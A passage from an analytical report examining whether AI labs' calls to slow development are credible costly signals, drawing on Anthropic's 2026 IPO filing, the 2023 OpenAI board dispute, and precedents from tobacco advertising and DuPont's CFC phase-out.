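*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down, and sorts them into four kinds by when the loss occurs.

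| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Policy statements, promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Testing facilities, licensing and registration |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender may recover them | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

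A promise to slow down belongs in the first row, and it is only as costly as the penalty for breaking it. If a company can break the promise without losing customers or staff, or losing a lawsuit, the promise is cheap talk even though it is public.

One of the paper's case studies compared OpenAI, which published a safety document with GPT-4, and Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT came out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports that the paper praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The paper treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

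According to NDTV, Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the delay. But the size of that loss is poor evidence of sincerity, because a decision shows only what a company was willing to lose given what it knew at the time, and few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so valuable. The delay also did not prevent a race. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that rumours of Anthropic's project led Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

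Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, also sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put the company at risk during a federal investigation, according to an email that Futurism describes, citing the New York Times. Toner later said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, as Hetzner (2024) recounts in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was a pretext, since removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority with which to appoint friendly directors.

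Tasha McCauley, another former director, supported part of Toner's account when testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman had misled a director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Sworn testimony is a stronger signal than an interview because lying under oath is a crime. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the board.

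The dispute also tested one of OpenAI's own signals. Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to trust the company, and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that this was a costly signal. The board fired him in November 2023, but staff threatened to leave, Microsoft applied pressure, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to fire him, but people with money at stake could reverse the decision. Toner and McCauley concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They had lost the dispute and had reasons to reach that conclusion, but the evidence of Altman's return does not depend on their account.

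### Four questions to ask

The theory suggests four questions about any statement in favour of slowing down.

**What does the speaker stand to lose?** The answer should compare what a sincere company and an insincere one would lose by making the statement. The potential loss can also differ between people in the same company. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories of the July 2026 petition withheld their names, which suggests that some of them expected signing openly to harm them. A named signature is therefore somewhat better evidence than an anonymous one, though the difference is smaller for employees whose company backed the petition.

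A conditional promise to slow is weaker evidence of sincerity when the company doubts its conditions will be met. If slowing would cost a company $10 billion, but the company sees only a 5% chance that its conditions will be met, its promise has an expected cost of $0.5 billion. A company that thinks the conditions are impossible can promise anything at no expected cost. Anthropic's condition in June, that its rivals verifiably slow too, is sensible in a stag hunt but hard to meet. A sincere company would probably work to make it achievable, for example by opening its own training to inspection.

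**Can outsiders check the statement?** *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but not lie. Most real communication falls in between. When a claim is easy to prove, silence is suspicious, because a company with a good result would usually publish it. An auditor with access could check "We have not started training our next model", but not "we take safety seriously".

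The 60% in the example above is the chance that the speaker would make the statement even without any concern about safety. One can estimate it by imagining a company with the same business but no such concern, and asking whether its public relations department would approve the statement.

### Statements against interest

People tend to believe a speaker who admits something damaging. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that exposed the speaker to such serious loss that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. A company's warning that its own product could be catastrophic seems to belong in this category. An insincere company should rarely give such a warning, which would make it strong evidence.

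A call for slowing may only look like a statement against interest, since it may also advertise a product or spare every company the expense of racing. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' apparent sacrifice restrains competition and harms their customers.

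The suit is only an allegation, but it shows that calling for a joint slowdown can expose a company to legal risk. That risk is a poor test of sincerity because sincere and insincere companies face it equally, and Spence's condition requires it to differ between them.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when someone confesses and blames others in the same account, the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts that incriminate the speaker. An appeal for slower AI can be divided in the same way. "AI is dangerous and all labs should slow" puts most of the burden on others, while "Our model failed this test, and we will not sell it until it passes" puts it on the speaker. Support for a rule is stronger evidence when the rule would hurt the speaker more than its rivals.

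### Sincerity and truth

All of this evidence bears on whether a company means what it says, but even a very large sacrifice may reveal little about whether AI is as dangerous as the company believes.

Suppose an observer puts the chance that a certain danger is real at 30%, and knows that a lab's leaders sincerely believe in it. How much their belief should change the estimate depends on how they came to hold it. People who already feared AI may have founded the lab and joined its staff. If the leaders would believe in the danger in 90% of cases where it was real and in 60% of cases where it was not, their belief raises the estimate to only 39%. Self-interest can also distort sincere beliefs, in either direction.

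An insincere speaker may still be right, and outsiders can sometimes check a claim without trusting the speaker. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, they did not have to trust OpenAI's motives, because the victim was another company with its own records.

A legislator considering a limit on AI training mainly needs to know whether the danger is real, and can learn more about that from tests and incidents than from the tone of a chief executive's essay. If the legislator is considering relying on voluntary promises instead, they also need to know whether the companies would keep those promises when doing so became expensive.

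## Company accounts: what training, retraining and delay cost

Until 26 October 2026, outsiders had to guess what slowing down would cost Anthropic. That day the company filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than a remark in an interview. The accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covered the period to the end of June. Amendments on 2 and 10 November added accounts for the third quarter and raised the total Anthropic had promised to spend, mostly on computing.

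### Revenue and costs

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and its computing costs nearly tripled. The figures below come from the filing, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter computing cost is the nine-month total minus the second- and third-quarter costs.

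| Billions of dollars, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. A further $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, without such charges and share-based pay, the company kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, down from 19 cents a quarter earlier. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares.

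Serving customers accounted for just over a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts that cost at $2.4 billion, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The whole computing bill was about $8.9 billion, and the remaining $6.5 billion or so presumably went mostly to training new models and the research behind them. (Kahn's own figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, exceeds the whole bill, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries.) On these numbers, serving customers is very profitable, and Anthropic's losses come from preparing the next model.

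The best comparable figures for OpenAI are for 2025. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. But as recently as the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic was also spending more than it earned, with less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The two companies' figures therefore differ partly because they come from different years.

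### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Press reports put the total of Anthropic's future computing bills at anywhere from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Besides Kahn, Tully and Rijo, the table uses Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

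| Total | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing, meaning capacity in other companies' data centres | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion plus leases of chips | Kahn |
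| Roughly $800 billion | Computing commitments in the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, as of the 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the $125–150 billion that would buy more use of Google's chips in 2028–2031. Adding it would take the largest total past $1 trillion. Most of the money is not due soon, though. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

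A company considering a slowdown mainly needs to know what it would owe for computers it left idle. Under a take-or-pay commitment, a customer must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. By Sean's count, the least Anthropic must pay under these commitments is $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. These minimums make up 31% of the $895.4 billion. Tully counts more broadly and classes $441 billion as non-cancellable, about half of the latest total.

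The remaining commitments are a mix of firm and cancellable ones. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, but either side could end an early deal between them, worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice. Even under its firm contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. A reasonable estimate is that Anthropic would still have to pay a third to a half of the total if it slowed down.

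At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, by Sacra's figures, or about 1.5% of what it has promised to pay. About 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports.

### The retraining cycle

Because customers can leave easily, a lab has to keep replacing its models. It pays for research and training before a new model earns anything. When the model comes out, it is the best available for some kinds of work, so the lab can charge a high price. Then a rival releases a better model, or a much cheaper one that is nearly as good, and the lab has to lower its price. A model's earning life is the time during which it brings in good revenue. To charge high prices again, the lab needs a new model, which has usually cost more to train than the last one.

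thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, gives two reasons why earning lives are short. A programmer can switch to another company's model by changing one setting. Competitors can also train a model on the outputs of a leading one, a technique called distillation, and get similar performance for a fraction of the original cost. Some of these competitors publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run or adapt them. Sacra gives the example of Cursor, a maker of programming software, which built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

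There is little direct evidence on how long a model earns money after release. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), believes that labs have only a few months after release to recoup their costs before competition reduces their profit margins. Ball was criticising government limits on who could use new models, so he had a reason to stress the cost of delay.

Prices partly support this view. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at 80% of the price of GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also launched at 80% of its predecessor's price. But Anthropic put the effect of price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters at about $600 million, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, and growing use more than made up for it. A model can be surpassed within months and still earn well for longer, at least while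 demand is growing this fast.

Amodei explained the finances of the cycle with round numbers in a 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his example, each model costs ten times as much as the last and brings in twice its cost the following year. This excludes the cost of serving customers.

| Billions of dollars | Revenue from last year's model | Training the next model | Company's result |
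|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Each model is a good investment, yet the company loses more each year because it is always paying for a successor larger than the model it is selling. If it stopped training after 2025, it would collect $20 billion in 2026 from the third model, with no new training to pay for. Its accounts would look strong until it lost its customers to a rival's model.

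If the third model were late and a rival's better model still ended its earning life in December 2026, a three-month delay would cut its revenue from $20 billion to $15 billion. With a six-month delay, it would only recover its $10 billion cost, and with a nine-month delay it would lose $5 billion. In general, a model that would return *m* times its cost over an earning life of *L* months can be up to *L*(1 − 1/*m*) months late before it loses money. When *m* is 2, that is half the earning life. If the earning life were only four months, a six-week delay would cut revenue by about a third.

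Unlike the company in Amodei's example, Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while still training new models, because its revenue had outgrown its costs. But a late model would still shorten the period when Anthropic can charge the most.

Postponing a training run also saves less than research budgets suggest. In *Most of OpenAI’s 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly on research, and that only a minority of the research spending went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate is old for this industry, but if the pattern still holds, a lab that postpones its next big training run and continues its experiments frees only a small part of its computing capacity. What it learns in the meantime may also improve the later run.

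### What a six-week delay would cost

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a model came six weeks late and the company lost 10% of its revenue over that time, it would lose about $0.8 billion. That would have more than doubled the quarter's operating loss, but it is less than half the charge for matching donations and about half a percent of the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

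The 10% is an assumption, and the answer also depends on what happens to the computers that would have trained the model. Suppose the postponed run would have used a fifth of the research computing, or about 15% of the whole computing bill. Over six weeks, that capacity costs about $0.7 billion. The lab might leave it idle, use it instead of renting other computing at the same cost, or sell it to customers as inference for twice what it costs.

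| Revenue lost for six weeks | Computers idle | Computers replace rented ones | Computers serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$0.2 billion | +$0.5 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| 10% | −$0.8 billion | −$0.1 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 25% | −$2.0 billion | −$1.3 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The idle column probably overstates what a delay would cost Anthropic in late 2026. A company that rents $5.0 billion of expensive computing in one quarter is short of capacity, so it could probably use any spare computers, provided that they suit inference as well as training. A short delay might then cost almost nothing or even make money, which would make it weaker as a costly signal. To work out how much Anthropic gave up by postponing pretraining in November, an outsider would need to know how the computers were used instead.

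A delay costs much more if customers who leave don't come back. Losing 10% of revenue for a year, at the third-quarter rate, would cost $6.8 billion. A delay may also slow a company's growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. If that rate continued and all of the growth depended on new models, a six-week delay would leave revenue at any later date about 16% lower than without the delay, a difference of about $4 billion in the fourth quarter. This estimate is close to a worst case, because some growth also comes from people finding new uses for models they already have.

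### Why the same costs make a joint slowdown attractive

When every lab delays together, customers have no better model to switch to. In Amodei's example, a company that is six months late alone loses $10 billion of revenue. If all its rivals are six months late too, its third model still brings in $20 billion, only later, and its second model keeps earning $2 billion a year for another six months, so the company gains $1 billion. It can also put off paying for a fourth model, which would cost $100 billion at the same rate of increase.

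Anthropic's actual accounts also suggest a large saving. If about three-quarters of its computing goes on research, it spent roughly $7 billion on research computing in the third quarter. Halving that spending under a joint agreement, with revenue unchanged, would have turned its operating loss of $0.6 billion into a profit of about $3 billion. OpenAI had even more to gain from a slowdown, based on its 2025 figures.

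Two commentators pointed to this motive soon after Amodei's September essay. Albergotti (2026), in Semafor's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that safety concerns motivate the call for pacing, but argued that pacing would also relieve several business problems, or "overhangs", that rapid improvement has created for the labs.

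A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Thompson had expected labs that build the model and harness together to earn high profits, because customers could not easily switch models. But Microsoft now has its own harness that can switch between models from several companies. A lab with more time between models could work on products that customers would find harder to leave.

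The argument is plausible, but one would expect pacing to benefit the labs financially whether or not they are sincere. Not all companies would share the benefit. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up.

### Why the savings may not appear

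The most obvious difficulty is that halving research would not halve the bill if Anthropic has already committed to pay for the computers. It would have to sell the spare capacity as inference, and so would its rivals if they also cut research. If every lab divided its computing as Anthropic seems to, with about 27% serving customers, moving half of the research share would more than double the supply of inference. Prices would probably fall, perhaps steeply. A lab could therefore sell its spare capacity at the going price if it paused alone, but might not be able to if the whole industry paused.

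Slowing could also expose leading labs to cheaper competitors. thomaaaskirk argues that these labs can charge high prices only because they keep improving their models. Once progress slows, distilled and open-weight models catch up, and competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the computers. On this view, slowing would shorten the period of high profits, but the effect depends on who has to slow. If Chinese open-weight developers and smaller American companies stay outside the agreement, the cost relief lasts only until they catch up. Under a law or treaty that covered them too, labs could earn money from old models for much longer. The prospect of cost relief therefore gives labs a reason to want broad rules, but only a weak reason to want a pact among three or four American companies.

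Anthropic is also counting on growth to meet its computing contracts. After the first year's $70.7 billion, its commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is $68 billion a year. To keep computing at its third-quarter share of 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times as much. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A joint slowdown that held revenue near its present level would therefore ease Anthropic's finances for a year or so, but the company would then have serious trouble meeting its commitments.

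At a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes, Amodei said that Anthropic must order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will earn from it. If it orders too little, customers go elsewhere, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. But a plan for weak demand may not cover a long halt in training, and Anthropic's computing commitments have grown a great deal since then.

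Slowing development would cost labs less if they had advance notice, which a sudden pause would not give them. One contributor to the forum discussion *how the ai labs make profit maybe eventually* guessed that labs might need two years' notice to cancel future data centres cheaply and one year's to postpone them at a manageable cost.

A lab with Anthropic's contracts therefore has a financial reason to prefer pacing to a pause. It can use the computing it has contracted for to serve customers as well as train models. If training continues slowly while sales of inference grow, the lab can still pay its suppliers, and it spends less each year on competing with other labs. A long halt that stopped revenue from growing would endanger the company. Amodei publicly supports pacing and opposes stopping, which fits these finances closely. His position also fits the view that a complete stop is unenforceable,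 so this doesn't prove a financial motive, but it is a reason to discount Anthropic's arguments against a pause more than its arguments for pacing.

### What the share listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At 25 times annual profit, a fairly high price for a mature business, that valuation would require $70 billion in profit a year. This is more than Anthropic's entire annualized revenue, so buyers are paying for growth that has yet to happen.

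The direct cost of a delay is tiny compared with this valuation. A 1% fall in the share price would take $17.5 billion off the value of the company, more than twenty times the $0.8 billion from the six-week example. Shareholders' reaction depends on whether they see a delay as a brief pause or as a sign that Anthropic will fall behind. Falling behind would worry them more if Mowshowitz is right that the core of the business plan in the prospectus is to have AI speed up AI research, which is the process that pacing is supposed to restrain.

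Shareholders who dislike a slowdown cannot easily vote out Anthropic's leadership. Under the terms in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives them more legal room than most boards to accept lower profits. But Mowshowitz doubts that the trust adds much protection on safety. He describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

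Large suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have mixed interests because they have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing, so they profit when it spends more. By Sean's calculation, Amazon's $110 billion contract alone makes up about 19% of its cloud division's unfilled orders. But such business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

Investors still have influence because Anthropic will probably need more of their money. The listing brought in tens of billions of dollars, but even with the $146.6 billion it had in September, the company cannot meet its commitments up to 2030 without rapid growth or new funds. A low share price would make those funds more expensive. It would also reduce the value of the shares employees receive as pay. If researchers left as a result, Anthropic would fall behind other labs regardless of what its founders decided.

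Investors' first reaction to a delay seems to have been mild. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, four days after Amodei announced the postponed training run. Many other things moved the price in those weeks, and six weeks is a short period. Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, so outsiders will be able to compare its revenue and computing costs before and after any longer delay.

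## Cases from other industries whose companies backed limits on themselves

Companies in other industries have also asked governments to restrict their own products. American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television in 1969, the chemical company DuPont supported limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986, and Philip Morris backed federal regulation of tobacco in the 2000s. Researchers have since studied these companies' sales, prices and internal documents, so we can compare the companies' statements with what they stood to gain.

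### How a limit can pay

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analysed this for a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

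Suppose the dominant firm has a share *m* = 60% of the market, and a 1% rise in price makes customers buy *d* = 0.4% less and small firms supply *f* = 1% more. A new product standard then adds $1 to the cost of each unit the small firms make. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by $1 divided by 1 + *d*/((1 − *m*)*f*), or $0.50. If the standard costs the dominant firm only $0.20 a unit, it earns $0.30 more on every unit. But if customers can easily do without the product, so that *d* is 2%, the price rises by only $0.17 and the dominant firm earns less than before.

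Predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out, is expensive and may fail. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no competitor leaves the market, and it does not require government action. Salop and Scheffman list advertising and research races among the ways to do it, so a rich AI company could raise its competitors' costs by racing as well as by supporting rules.

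Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explains how limits backed by industry win political support. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they sell more when bars and stores are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Yandle arrived at the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, when some industry representatives seemed afraid that he would get rid of costly rules.

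In AI the two roles are harder to separate, because the same company, or even the same person, may fill both.

### Cigarettes and the 1971 broadcasting ban

Six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes in the 1960s. They competed mainly through advertising, about 70% of it on television and radio. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, because the commercials mostly took smokers from other brands.

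Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), recounts that Joseph Cullman of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, told the Senate in July 1969 that cigarette companies would end broadcast commercials by September 1970. Their one condition was an exemption from antitrust law, because a joint withdrawal might count as collusion. Amodei also named antitrust law as an obstacle to coordinating the pace of AI.

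Cigarette companies were already under pressure. The Federal Communications Commission had proposed its own ban on cigarette commercials, and it required stations that ran them to give free time to anti-smoking messages. That airtime was worth about $50 million a year, and cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year while the messages ran. Congress banned the commercials in 1970, effective January 1971. Once the commercials stopped, stations no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages.

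Doron reports that the tobacco industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that spending stayed well below the earlier average for the next five years. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, agrees about the sharp fall but finds that spending passed its old level within five years. Qi's figures are probably more reliable, since they draw on confidential company data disclosed in tobacco lawsuits. The published version of the paper attributes 74% of the rebound to the dynamics of competition between the companies and 26% to learning. The companies had shifted to competing through print, sponsorship, coupons and payments to retailers.

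To test whether the ban helped the industry, Iwasaki and Tremblay compared its actual costs in each year from 1963 to 2002 with the lowest cost of achieving the same sales. On average, about 20% of costs were avoidable before the ban, and about 10% between 1971 and 1986. Most of the improvement came from a better mix of advertising. When they allowed for changes in demand and costs, they still found that the mix had improved, but they could not distinguish the effect on total costs from zero.

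Studies disagree about how the ban on TV cigarette advertising affected profits and competition. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) concluded that the ban reduced competition and found that the industry's profits rose. *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) found no such benefit in tobacco companies' share prices. Bihari and Seldon (2006) estimated that the ban reduced the companies' market power. The companies very likely saved money for a few years, but a lasting gain is much less certain.

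The evidence on whether the ban kept new companies out is also indirect. Doron argues that a new company could hardly establish a national brand without television. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) offers some support, because smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand after the ban. But they also became more sensitive to price, which would have helped a new company selling low-priced cigarettes.

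The 1971 ban on cigarette commercials did little for public health at first. Total cigarette sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year over the next five years, partly because the population grew. Consumption per person rose only slightly before a long decline. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on demand before or after 1971, which would explain why removing the commercials did not reduce smoking. Losing the anti-smoking messages may have mattered more. *Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) estimated that spending $1.5 billion on public education over five years could reduce tobacco use by about 2%. It also found that comprehensive advertising bans reduce smoking but partial bans do little.

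An investor could have found a commercial motive for Cullman's offer, though the offer itself did not reveal one. In 1968 the brokerage Smith, Barney had estimated that an advertising ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies. Cigarette sales had also kept growing in Italy and Britain after advertising bans. Several members of Congress objected at the time that the bill protected the industry. The named challenger in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971) was a broadcaster, which stood to lose advertising revenue.

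### DuPont and CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the company's response. In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it lobbied for delay, and when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade association to resist them. In September 1986 it announced its support for limits on world production, and in March 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

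DuPont said both decisions were based on the science. The timing in 1988 supports this, since the company acted within a week of a report that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month its chairman, Richard Heckert, had written to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a case study by a campaign group. A DuPont executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect made its choice in 1986, when it began moving towards substitutes, and that the 1988 report only sped up the process.

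The substitutes gave DuPont a commercial reason to support limits on CFCs. American manufacturers had largely stopped using CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, which left DuPont with spare capacity and thin profits. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were freely available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont manager Michael Parr describes the business as one where "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

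DuPont also had reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of American restrictions on spray cans, while European governments let their own companies continue. The environmental group NRDC then sued the EPA and won a settlement that obliged the agency to decide on domestic CFC production, as NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts. A treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors too. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that committed countries to halving CFC production, after US officials assured it that European companies would not gain an advantage.

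In 1980, scientists were predicting that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, DuPont's profits from CFCs were already poor, and its chemists had identified possible substitutes. Yet DuPont fought the EPA, so neither the scientific warning nor the prospect of selling a more expensive product was enough to win its support for limits. By 1986, the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had made strict American rules seem likely, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing production would deplete ozone significantly. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. They do not establish how much each factor influenced DuPont's managers.

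DuPont profited less than it had hoped. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for its substitutes, or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Although DuPont had a commercial motive, the public gained much more than the company did, because DuPont's support helped bring about a worldwide phase-out of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

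Even experts could not infer that motive from DuPont's 1986 announcement. European producers were right to look for a commercial interest, but they wrongly suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes, where its progress was limited.

The 1975 pledge resembled the conditional stance of some AI companies, except that DuPont judged whether the condition had been met. DuPont kept the promise, but only after 13 years, when doing so had become much cheaper. Its support for one environmental rule was also a poor guide to the business's later conduct. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, met the head of the EPA in 2017 to discuss its newest coolants. According to The Intercept (2018), Chemours wanted help holding off more environmentally friendly alternatives.

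### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the law, while its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this kind of split, since limits on marketing do the least harm to the company with the best-known brand, in this case Marlboro. But the split does not prove the theory, because competitors might also have opposed a law that simply reduced smoking.

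Philip Morris changed its position under pressure. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes heavy legal losses and collapsing public opinion in the late 1990s. In 1998, Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* reports that in 1999, while the industry was fighting the FDA's authority in court, an internal Philip Morris presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some unresolved scientific questions.

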